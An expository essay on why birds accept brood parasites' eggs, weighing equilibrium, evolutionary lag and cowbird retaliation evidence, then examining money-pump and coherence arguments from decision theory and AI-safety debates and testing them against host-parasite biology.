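Splendid fairy-wrens accept the eggs and chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. The cuckoo chick evicts the host's young, so a parasitised nest produces no fairy-wrens. Even so, Brooker and Brooker argued in 1996 that fairy-wrens that accept can do as well as those that reject.

Breeding seasons in Australia commonly last five months, so a pair that has raised a cuckoo often has time to nest again. Young fairy-wrens stay on their parents' territory at least until the next year, and a territory can hold only so many. Pairs that have raised their own brood are therefore less likely to breed again that season, and a pair that lost its first brood to a cuckoo can catch up with them by nesting again.

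The cuckoo removes one fairy-wren egg when it lays its own. From a clutch of three, a bird that ejects the cuckoo's egg raises two young, which may be enough to keep it from nesting again. A bird that accepts the egg goes on to raise a full brood of three in a later nest.

Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem (1998), in *Acceptance by the splendid fairy-wren of parasitism by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo*, objected that the argument works only if the birds stop breeding at particular numbers of young. They compared two stopping rules for pairs with enough time to nest repeatedly:

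| The pair stops breeding when it has | Young raised by an acceptor | Young raised by an ejecter parasitised once | Young raised by an ejecter parasitised twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three young | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| More than two young | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If a pair will breed again after raising three young, the acceptor raises two full broods and does better than the ejecter. If three young are enough to stop a pair from breeding, the acceptor stops after one brood, while the ejecter, with two young, nests again and does better. Real pairs also lose single chicks, and Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem note that this would remove the acceptor's advantage even if three young did not stop a pair from breeding.

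They also object that a fairy-wren could desert. A female that abandons the cuckoo's egg and builds a new nest raises as many young as one that accepts it, without spending weeks feeding a cuckoo. Davies similarly argues that a long season may explain why a cuckoo does fairy-wrens little harm, but not why they bother to raise it.

Brooker and Brooker also acknowledged that pairs on poor territories would do better to reject, because they run out of time for more nests. They expected acceptance to prevail because successful pairs produce most of the next generation. But some of their young end up on poor territories. If rejection helps there and makes no difference elsewhere, it should spread.

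In their reply, *Why do splendid fairy-wrens always accept cuckoo eggs?*, Brooker and Brooker (1998) agreed that acceptance cannot be better than rejection unless rejection has some disadvantage. They then compared the payoffs of accepting, deserting and ejecting in three models, one of which deals with total acceptance by splendid fairy-wrens.

Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem still regarded equilibrium as realistic for fairy-wrens. If a cuckoo does little harm, even a small loss from rejection makes acceptance better. But selection for rejection is then also weak, so fairy-wrens could still be in a lag after a long history with cuckoos. Suppose that a pair loses 5% of its young for the year by raising a cuckoo and that 20% of pairs are parasitised. An error-free rejecter would gain 1%, and a gene for rejection would need about 1,150 generations to spread from 0.1% to 99% of the population. If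 a pair loses 10% of its young through a mistake, the gain disappears once rejecters make mistakes in about one in eight unparasitised nests. We cannot tell which explanation applies without knowing the error rate, and Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem concluded that the data were not enough to choose between them.

### Parasites that punish rejection

The disadvantages of rejection considered so far come from the host's own errors and limited options. In 1979, Amotz Zahavi suggested that parasites might add another by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. If it is correct, a host accepts the egg because rejecting it would put the whole brood at risk.

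Manuel Soler and colleagues reported the first experimental support for retaliation in 1995. They removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from some magpie nests, which then lost their contents more often than parasitised nests left alone. Magpies can raise some of their own chicks beside this cuckoo, so they have something to lose. However, magpies in Spain had already begun to reject odd eggs more often as parasitism rose, so retaliation was evidently not enough to keep them all accepting.

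#### The prothonotary warbler experiment

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested whether the parasites themselves destroy the nests. They worked in Illinois with prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that nest in holes and accept cowbird eggs. They got the idea by accident. In earlier years they had put nest boxes on greased poles to keep predators out, and at least 95% of the nests had succeeded. In 2002 they removed cowbird eggs from 50 of these protected nests for another study, and only 60% succeeded.

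For the new experiment, they used the width of the entrance hole to control whether cowbirds could enter. A 44 mm hole admitted both species, and a 32 mm hole admitted only warblers. They followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair, over four seasons.

| What happened at the nest | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed the cowbird eggs, and cowbirds could still enter | 46 | 56% |
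| No cowbird had laid, and cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| The cowbird eggs stayed, and cowbirds could enter | 32 | 6% |
| Researchers removed the cowbird eggs and then shut cowbirds out | 16 | 0% |
| Researchers shut cowbirds out from the start | 16 | 0% |

No one saw a cowbird destroy these nests, but the evidence against cowbirds is strong. The researchers removed eggs from the first and fourth groups, and only nests that cowbirds could enter were destroyed. House wrens, which destroy other birds' eggs, do not live in the area. Cowbirds could also enter 17 unparasitised nests that warblers began after cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, and all 17 survived.

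Warblers of this species do not reject cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs themselves. Nests without the eggs produced 60% fewer warblers than nests that kept them. This shows what a mutant that rejected the eggs would face, which researchers cannot learn by watching a species in which every bird accepts them.

The 20% loss among unparasitised nests suggests that cowbirds also destroy nests to make the owners lay a new clutch, which the cowbirds can then parasitise. Biologists call this farming. When 20 warblers lost a nest and built another, cowbirds laid in 85% of the new nests, compared with 36% of other nests at the same time.

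Farming might also explain some of the apparent punishment. A cowbird knows where it has laid and may return to those nests more often than to others. If it finds no cowbird egg there, it may destroy the clutch to get another chance to lay, even if it has no specific response to rejection. The effect on the warbler is the same if keeping the egg protects the nest.

#### How general retaliation is

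The experiment covered one nesting attempt for each pair, so it did not measure how many young the warblers raised over a season or lifetime. A pair that lost its nest could have made up some of the loss if its next nest had escaped cowbirds, but few of these later nests did. Nest boxes are also easier for a cowbird to find and watch than the hidden open nests of most hosts. Hoover and Robinson note that reducing cowbird numbers to protect other hosts has lowered nest losses in some places but not in others.

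*Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (2022) examined another host that accepts cowbird eggs, the dark-eyed junco. Removing cowbird eggs from junco nests did not lead to retaliation. Cowbirds may therefore punish rejection only in some places or by some hosts, in which case the threat of retaliation cannot explain acceptance across all their host species.

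#### When a threat makes acceptance worthwhile

Punishing a host for rejecting an egg takes effort and cannot bring the egg back. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014) showed in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* that punishment can still benefit the parasite if the host learns. The parasite destroys the nest, returns to lay in the replacement, and gains if the host now accepts the egg.

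In *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (2016), the same researchers added farming parasites, which destroy a nest before laying. The model has hosts that always accept, hosts that always reject, and hosts that change their response after an attack. The most successful flexible hosts reject at first and accept only after a parasite has retaliated. They never do worse than hosts that always reject, so the outcome depends on whether they do better than hosts that always accept.

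Four quantities decide this:

- n is what the host loses by raising the parasite's chick.
- r is what it loses by rejecting the egg.
- d is what it loses by having to nest again.
- m is the chance that the egg belongs to a parasite that retaliates.

Rejecting first costs r, plus n + d if the parasite retaliates and the host gives in. Accepting at once costs n. The host does better to accept at once when

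m > (n − r) / (n + d)

If rejecting an egg does the host no harm in itself, and raising a parasitic chick and nesting again each lose the host one chick of its own, accepting is better when more than half the eggs belong to retaliators. If raising the parasitic chick loses the host 2.5 chicks, that threshold rises to 71%. Threats therefore work best on hosts that lose little by accepting. At the 56% rate of destruction in Illinois, accepting would be better if raising a cowbird lost the host less than about 1.3 times as many chicks as nesting again.

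When most hosts accept at once, punishing is wasted effort, and parasites that do not punish leave more young. When few parasites punish, hosts do better to reject first. That makes punishment profitable again, and the cycle repeats. The model has a balance point at which the share of constant acceptors is

1 − √(1 − b)

Here b is the number of eggs a retaliator lays in a season, as a fraction of the number a farmer lays. If retaliators lay 10% fewer eggs, b is 0.9 and about 68% of hosts always accept at equilibrium. But the equilibrium is unstable. A population that starts near it moves away in ever larger cycles, so the share of acceptors observed in any one year may be far from 68%.

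Farming alone does not lead hosts to accept, because farming parasites destroy the nest before laying, and accepting their egg cannot prevent that. Abou Chakra and colleagues conclude that widespread acceptance in their model requires parasites that retaliate. The exception is a host that loses more by rejecting the egg than by raising the parasite. It accepts permanently without any threat, as at an ordinary equilibrium. When hosts lose less by rejecting, they and the parasites keep adapting to each other in cycles, and hosts can be behind for part of every cycle however long the two have lived together.

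These results depend on retaliators returning to the same host. An earlier model assumed that retaliators were no more likely to return than other parasites, and it predicted that hosts should always reject. In Illinois, cowbirds parasitised most of the replacement nests, but Hoover and Robinson did not identify which females laid in them.

#### Why threats fail for evicting parasites

The threat of retaliation works only if accepting the parasite's egg would leave the host some of its own young. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood, so it would do no worse if the cuckoo destroyed its nest. If it rejects the egg and the cuckoo does not retaliate, it keeps 1.75 eggs on average. If the cuckoo does retaliate, the warbler can nest again and may escape parasitism the second time. Hoover and Robinson apply the same reasoning to the smallest cowbird hosts, which usually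 lose all or nearly all of their young to a cowbird.

Retaliation could work for an evicting parasite only if the host also gained something later by accepting. Abou Chakra and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which parasites reward acceptors by leaving their second clutch alone. Cuckoos would then have to remember which nests had accepted, and hosts would need enough time for a second brood after raising a cuckoo. Retaliation is therefore unlikely to explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, and any equilibrium in that species would have to depend on some other disadvantage of rejecting them.

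### Comparisons across species

If acceptance is an equilibrium, species that lose little to parasites should accept more often than species that lose a lot. *The evolution of egg rejection by cuckoo hosts in Australia and Europe* tested the version of this idea that the Brookers had applied to fairy-wrens, in which accepting is better for hosts that can raise a cuckoo with little effort, have time to nest again and lay small clutches. The researchers put model eggs unlike the host's own into the nests of hosts and non-hosts on both continents.

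They found little support for the idea. Hosts rejected more eggs than non-hosts, and rejection also varied with cuckoo size and with how well a bird could see inside the nest. They suggest that parasitism is always harmful enough to favour defences, and that practical limits such as a dark nest determine which defences evolve. A dark nest fits either explanation, because it may make mistakes so common that acceptance is best, or it may only make rejection slower to evolve.

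In 2015, Iliana Medina and Naomi Langmore compared egg-rejection experiments on 198 species. Species were more likely to have evolved rejection if their parasite was large compared with them, or if its chick evicted the host's young. The equilibrium explanation predicts this, because the benefit of rejecting grows with the harm a parasite does. The lag explanation predicts it too, because rejection spreads faster when that benefit is larger. Former hosts rejected about as often as current ones, which is harder to explain if rejection has serious disadvantages, unless the birds stopped rejecting when no parasite was around.

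Bård Stokke and colleagues looked for these mistakes more directly in 2016 by recording how often eggs disappeared from unparasitised nests of actual or potential cuckoo hosts. These losses set an upper limit on how often hosts mistakenly reject their own eggs, and they were rare and small compared with the harm a cuckoo does.

For reed warblers, the critical parasitism rate, below which accepting is better than rejecting, is about 9% if rejecters make mistakes in 14% of unparasitised nests. It falls to 3.3% if they make mistakes in 5% of these nests, and to 1.4% if they do so in 2%. With so few mistakes, the equilibrium explanation would account for acceptance only where cuckoos were very rare.

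This evidence is strongest for hosts that already reject most foreign eggs. Birds that accept every egg never reject their own by mistake, so few of their eggs should go missing. A low rate of loss in such a species doesn't show how often a new rejecter would make mistakes.

### Telling equilibrium from lag in one host

If a host that rejects raises more young than one that accepts at the present parasitism rate, acceptance is an evolutionary lag; otherwise, it can be an equilibrium. The comparison has to cover at least a whole season, since a host may nest again, and include unparasitised nests, where a host that rejects may harm its own brood by mistake.

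A population that contains both acceptors and rejecters does not by itself favour either explanation, because the mixture could be stable or could be a stage in the spread of rejection. In a stable mixture, the two kinds of bird should breed equally well. Researchers could check this by marking the birds and counting the young each raises. They would have to compare birds of the same age, because older females may both reject more and breed more successfully. They would also have to test each bird repeatedly, because the same bird may accept at one time and reject at another.

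Where every host accepts, researchers can remove the parasite's egg themselves, as in Illinois, to learn what a rejecter would gain and whether the parasite would punish it. They would still have to estimate how often a rejecter would mistake its own eggs for foreign ones, perhaps from a close relative that does reject. Red wattlebirds, for example, lay eggs almost identical to those of noisy friarbirds, so the friarbirds' error rate is a reasonable first estimate of what a wattlebird that rejected koel eggs would lose to such mistakes.

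Davies concluded in 1999 that some hosts are at equilibrium and others are still partway through an arms race. He found convincing arguments and evidence for both explanations, but much of the evidence came from different birds, such as reed warblers for equilibrium and many cowbird hosts for lag. Finding an equilibrium in one host is therefore weak evidence that another host is at equilibrium. Davies recommended that researchers keep both possibilities in mind when they measure what a host gains and loses by rejecting.

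## The argument that exploiters force agents to be coherent

Dunnocks that keep cuckoo eggs appear to repeat a harmful mistake generation after generation. According to one general argument, this should not last, because exploiters make such mistakes so damaging that selection removes them. The argument combines rational choice theory with a claim about evolution. Most people who have debated it had advanced AI systems in mind, but it applies to any agents that compete and reproduce.

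The mistake in question is incoherence. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent with maximising some expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts from prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent satisfies expected utility theory if there is a function u that gives every outcome o a number, such that the agent likes prospect X at least as much as prospect Y exactly when

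Σ u(o) × p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) × p_Y(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and the sums run over all outcomes. An agent can want anything under the theory, as long as one set of numbers fits all its preferences. No numbers fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

### A money pump with prices

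A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts for an academic. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only $500 less. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than the prestige.

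The academic starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to exchange A for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. He agrees to every trade and ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less. His preferences haven't changed, so the dean can begin again.

An academic who knows all three offers in advance can escape by reasoning backwards. He sees that once he holds B, he will pay to return to A. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and less money, and he prefers C to that. So he pays $20 for C and then refuses to trade it for B.

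Gustafsson shows that a different order of offers catches even this academic. The dean first offers to let him keep A for a $20 fee and end the matter there. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The academic works backwards again:

- At the last offer he would take C, which he prefers to A.
- At the offer before it he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B.
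- At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A with a $20 fee. He likes A enough to pay, so he pays.

He could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson makes small changes to the contracts to extend this pump until the victim pays more than a million dollars.

A money pump is evidence of incoherence only if the victim knows as much about the coming offers as the exploiter does. An agent with consistent preferences can still lose to a better-informed opponent, so a bird that keeps an egg it cannot tell from its own is not necessarily incoherent.

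### From money pumps to selection

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, but this does not imply that agents with such preferences will disappear. *Agency and Coherence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds the evolutionary step, and its author labels the idea as speculation.

*Agency and Coherence* starts with a population of replicators that have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others reach a useful situation by a wasteful route. A few happen to have reflexes that never undo each other's effects, and these replicators reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Selection removes wasteful loops one at a time, so no part of a replicator has to check that its reflexes fit together.

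This first stage needs no exploiters. Once there are coherent agents, they can profit from the incoherent ones, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. An indifferent environment springs an incoherent agent's traps only by chance.
2. Exploiters seek out incoherent agents and set the traps on purpose.
3. Losses from incoherence therefore become frequent and large.
4. Selection then removes the incoherence.

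The post gives the first two steps in almost these words and concludes that selection against incoherence becomes stronger. It does not specify how much stronger, or whether the incoherence disappears.

### Why rare situations matter most

Exploiters would make little difference to errors that already harm an agent every day. An animal that walked in circles between three fruit trees would waste energy all season, and selection would act on that even without exploiters. Exploiters would make the most difference to errors that show up only in unusual circumstances, which seldom arise unless an exploiter creates them.

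Suppose a flaw is exposed in a fraction f of lifetimes, and an agent whose flaw is exposed loses a fraction L of its offspring. Avoiding the flaw gives an advantage of about f × L. If the flaw is exposed by chance in one lifetime in a thousand and the agent then loses a tenth of its offspring, the advantage is 0.01%. By the method used earlier for egg rejection, a gene that removed the flaw would take about 115,000 generations to go from 0.1% to 99% of the population. The effective population would also have to be about 10,000 for selection to outweigh chance.

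If exploiters create the same circumstances in a fifth of lifetimes and take 30% of the victim's young, the advantage rises to about 6%, and the gene spreads in about 190 generations. The flaw is the same in both cases, but an observer would expect it to disappear within a few centuries only in the second.

These figures assume that coherence is free. If it reduces an agent's offspring by a share c in every lifetime, it is worth having only when

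f × L > c

With c at 0.5%, selection would keep the flaw in the indifferent environment but remove it under the exploiters. The same kind of comparison applies to a reed warbler that rejects eggs.

The exploiters' own incentives also limit the pressure. Suppose an exploiter spends one unit of effort inspecting each agent and gains 20 units from each incoherent one it finds. Searching is worthwhile only while more than one agent in 20 is incoherent. As selection makes incoherent agents rarer, exploiters gain less from searching, and the pressure can fade before all the incoherence is gone.

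### A cheaper agent with a few errors

A reply beneath *Agency and Coherence* challenges the assumption that coherent agents do better. It compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that acts incoherently on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. The writer calculates that the faster agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps.

The figure follows if the two agents are racing and a single error ruins the task. The faster agent completes n steps without an error with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5% at 68 steps and just under 50% at 69. It finishes first whenever it makes no error, so it wins most races of 68 steps or fewer.

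The result depends on what happens after an error. If an agent can start the task again, and its success depends on how many tasks it completes in a given time, the coherent agent does better on any task of two or more steps. If an error wastes only the step on which it occurs, the two agents do equally well, because the faster agent needs an average of 1/0.99 attempts per step at 0.99 units each. The calculation therefore shows only that a small saving can make up for a small error rate when tasks are short or when speed decides who gets the prize, not that slightly incoherent agents generally win.

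The writer accepts that the calculation no longer applies once a coherent agent can exploit the errors, but points out that such an agent has to evolve first. If coherence brings little benefit in an indifferent world, exploiters may be slow to appear. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an exploiter only has to be good at profiting from one kind of error, not coherent in everything it does.

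The writer also notes that every real agent has some chance of error at each step. Selection can lower that chance, but each reduction probably takes more time, energy or machinery than the last, so a population could settle at a low rate of incoherence.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim than the four steps. She treats coherence arguments as describing an incentive and lists three ways it could change the agents that exist. An agent could notice and correct its own inconsistencies. The process that produces agents, such as design or selection, could favour consistent ones. Or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones.

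AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), mainly by Grace, sets out what has to be true for an agent to make itself coherent. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences that it never compares with one another. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that a series of good trades must have been good overall. Finally, it has to be able to change its own preferences.

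Selection can act without the agent noticing anything, so it avoids most of these conditions. But it requires inherited differences in coherence, and the realistic chance of loss must still be large. AI Impacts says the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

Grace cites humans as evidence that the pressure is limited, since they remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her example is the Allais paradox. In a common version, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

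Few of our ancestors can have faced a pair of choices like this, so chance alone would have done little to remove the inconsistency. But they lived among clever people with good reason to cheat them, so if exploiters reliably expose incoherence, we might expect this one to have shrunk. Grace is cautious about drawing conclusions from the human case, because the strength of the pressure depends on how hard a given agent is to reform, and because some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may benefit a social animal.

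#### Whose losses count

Incoherence is also hard to detect from behaviour alone. The computer scientist Rohin Shah pointed out that any series of actions maximises some utility function, for instance one that gives a value of 1 to that exact series and 0 to everything else. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but she may have wanted a holiday.

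Grace replies that coherence depends on what the agent wants. She imagines an assistant program that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one with morning classes, then saves $1 by promising to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes it has promised not to attend. This is inconsistent if the program wants its owner to have good facilities and plenty of money, but not if it just enjoys talking to the salesman.

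Selection, by contrast, acts on how many offspring an agent leaves, whatever the agent wants. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, another post from the same debate, points out that mammals seem to value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these evolved because they aided survival and reproduction. An animal could therefore be incoherent about things that hardly affect its offspring, and there would be little selection against it. It could also want something consistently and leave fewer young as a result. For example, a bird that wanted to feed every open mouth in its nest would be acting coherently when it fed a cuckoo.

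The four steps work only if the exploiter takes something that affects reproduction and a more coherent agent is better at keeping it.

### What the theorems show

People who expect capable agents to be coherent often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory can be exploited. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems cited proves this. He uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none.

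| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms | It does not mention dominated strategies or exploitation |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results with different starting points | The same |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It does not cover preferences |
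| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive |

The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity rules out the academic's cycle, and independence rules out the Allais choices. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley focuses on this axiom because an agent can violate it without being open to a money pump.

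Suppose that an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

An exploiter could try to use the gap by offering the agent the album in exchange for the egg with a dollar, and then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent might accept both swaps, since in each case it does not prefer what it gives up to what it gets, and it would end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make either swap, and Thornley gives a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg with the dollar for the album, it will not swap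 the album for the egg alone.

Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent is immune to every money pump aimed at the gaps in its preferences, even though no utility function fits those preferences.

His proof does not cover agents with cyclic preferences, such as the academic, and it applies less well to simple agents than to sophisticated ones. A replicator with fixed reflexes may not remember what it gave up, and usually does not know what it will be offered. Thornley would attribute its losses to ignorance, not to its preferences, but selection would act on the losses either way.

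#### Money pumps as small selection results

Money pumps can still matter without the theorems. One commenter on Thornley's post accepted that incomplete preferences do not immediately expose an agent to a pump, but found money pumps the most convincing argument for coherence. In this commenter's view, each money pump is in effect a small selection result for an adversarial setting. It describes a kind of agent and a series of offers that would make that agent lose. Where exploiters make those offers, agents of that kind will tend to become rarer, even if the pump is not a theorem about all agents.

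Read this way, money pumps support part of the four-step argument. Exploiters select against agents that lose to them, but an agent can stop losing without becoming coherent. It can follow Thornley's rule and keep its preferential gaps, or refuse to trade unless it strictly prefers what it is offered, a policy Thornley credits to John Wentworth. The academic could also protect himself by never dealing with the dean. Selection would favour whichever of these defences arose first or did the agent least harm.

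An agent following Wentworth's policy can also waste opportunities in a way that exploiters would not correct. Suppose the agent could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first trade because it does not strictly prefer the album, so it never gets the dollar. Nobody else gains from this, so no exploiter has a reason to seek out such agents.

In the comments on Thornley's post, one critic objected that few people hold the strong view he attacks, since a very capable agent could easily be incoherent about one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every incoherent agent would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Selection acts only on situations that agents actually meet, so the argument about exploiters depends on how often exploiters put incoherent agents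 in such situations and how much the victims then lose.

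## Testing the argument on hosts and parasites

Brood parasitism tests the argument that exploiters remove incoherence only if a host that accepts a cuckoo's egg or chick is incoherent, which is not obvious. It otherwise looks like a good test, because biologists have measured how often parasites lay in hosts' nests and how many young the hosts lose.

### What kind of mistake an accepting host makes

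A dunnock that raises a cuckoo could be going wrong in at least three ways. It could have inconsistent preferences, like the academic choosing among three contracts. It could have consistent preferences but falsely believe that the cuckoo is its own chick. Or it could have a goal that differs from reproductive success, such as feeding whatever begs in its nest.

Words like "belief" and "goal" can mislead when biologists apply them to animals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of *Portia*, a hunting spider that detours around obstacles as if it had planned its route. Experiments showed that it chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines. A biologist who credited the spider with a plan would misunderstand how it finds its way, and saying that a warbler "thinks" the cuckoo is its chick may be the same kind of error.

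Okasha also separates a behaviour's goal from its function, which is the effect that made selection favour it. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light. The goal is to keep the light they receive constant, but the benefit probably comes from something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. Similarly, the goal of a reed warbler's feeding may be to satisfy the begging in its nest. The function is to raise its own young, and the difference matters only when the begging chick is not the warbler's own.

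| Possible failure | Evidence from hosts | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent preferences | The experiments did not look for this | A consistent ranking of the options |
| False belief | Reed warblers reject most odd-looking eggs but keep nearly all well-matched ones | Better recognition |
| Goal that differs from reproductive success | Reed warblers feed a lone thrush chick as much as a cuckoo if a loudspeaker plays cuckoo calls | A feeding rule that depends on whose chick it is |

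False belief explains why hosts accept well-matched eggs better than it explains why they feed cuckoo chicks. A false belief should weaken as the evidence against it grows, yet most reed warblers keep feeding a cuckoo that has reached six times their weight. So the feeding rule probably does not depend on the chick's identity, although the experiments do not rule out a belief that is very hard to change.

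Some accepting hosts may not be making a mistake at all, such as the Daurian redstarts that kept foreign eggs they seemed to recognise.

### Consistent hosts still lose to parasites

The feeding rule that fits reed warblers combines mouth area and call rate into a single number for each brood, and the parents bring more food when the number is higher. Because the rule ranks broods by one number, it cannot produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. A utility function therefore fits the behaviour, but the cuckoo still exploits it. This consistency is inferred from the simplified rule, since the researchers did not test the warblers' choices for cycles.

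A bird whose goal was to feed begging chicks would lose a brood by raising a cuckoo, and more consistent preferences would not prevent that. A host whose goal was reproductive success could also lose broods to cuckoos. A reed warbler does best to accept well-matched eggs when cuckoos parasitise fewer than about 19% of nests. At the British average of 6%, a warbler that wanted as many young as possible and judged the odds correctly would therefore raise a cuckoo in about one nest in 17.

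A host could reduce its losses by seeing better, hiding its nest better or pursuing a different goal, without its choices becoming more consistent. Exploitation therefore creates pressure for coherence only when the exploiter profits from an inconsistency and the victim has no easier way to stop it.

An exploiter can make its victim less coherent. Okasha argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that all its traits serve its own survival and reproduction. His example of an organism that partly lacks this unity is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, and it causes the ant to climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant still forages as other ants do, so it behaves as if it were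 pursuing two incompatible goals.

A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is following a rule that evolved to help warblers raise their own chicks. Okasha does not discuss this case, but by his standard the warbler seems to keep its unity of purpose even though it loses its brood.

### Whether selection favours consistent choices

The argument also assumes that coherent agents leave more offspring than incoherent ones. But Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal following the strategy that maximises its fitness can violate transitivity, because the options on offer affect what it can expect later. Even an option it does not take may protect it against a run of bad luck. For instance, an animal might try a rich but unreliable food when a safe one is close by, and avoid the same food when there is no safe alternative.

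McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found the same for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain. According to their university, Bristol, earlier results depended on changes in the animal's own condition, while this one does not. The result requires that the foods on offer now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

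An invented example shows how this can happen. Food A gives 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, B gives 6 units and takes 5 minutes, and C gives 3 units and takes 1 minute. A and C appear together only in rich places, where the next food turns up a minute after the animal finishes eating. The other pairs appear in poor places, where the wait is 20 minutes. The animal stays in each place long enough to make the same choice many times.

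| Foods on offer | Wait for the next food | Energy per minute from each | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 minutes | A: 0.33, B: 0.24 | A |
| B and C | 20 minutes | B: 0.24, C: 0.14 | B |
| A and C | 1 minute | A: 0.91, C: 1.50 | C |

The animal prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the same cycle as the academic's. But it gets the most food possible in every place, so selection would preserve the cycle.

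*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, an online response to the 2014 paper, objects that such an animal may still be maximising utility, because the available options give it information. If "A in a poor place" and "A in a rich place" count as different options, the cycle disappears. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, likewise conclude that researchers can often redescribe a supposed case of selection for irrational choice so that it breaks no axiom. The objection is reasonable, but it means that an observer cannot tell whether an animal is incoherent from its choices alone.

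An exploiter could still take advantage of this animal by putting C beside A in a poor place. The animal would then take C and get 0.14 units a minute instead of 0.33. It would lose because the exploiter had faked a sign of plenty, much as a cuckoo chick's calls imitate those of a whole hungry brood. The animal could protect itself by using a more reliable sign, but its choices might still form a cycle.

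Experiments on animals have found both consistent and inconsistent choices. Huneman and Martens describe a study of rufous hummingbirds, which preferred the less variable of two nectar sources but chose the one with intermediate variability when offered three. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a nematode worm preferred odour 1 to odour 2, odour 2 to odour 3, and odour 3 to odour 1. This cycle was most reliable at doses that the researchers had adjusted to produce it, so it may be rare in nature. But *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male flies ranked females consistently and that their choices led to more offspring.

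### How parasites change the value of a defence

One premise of the argument is that exploiters make a rare trap common, and brood parasites do this. Without them, a bird would seldom find another species' egg in its nest, but they can lay in from under 1% of nests in some buntings to 68% in some great reed warblers.

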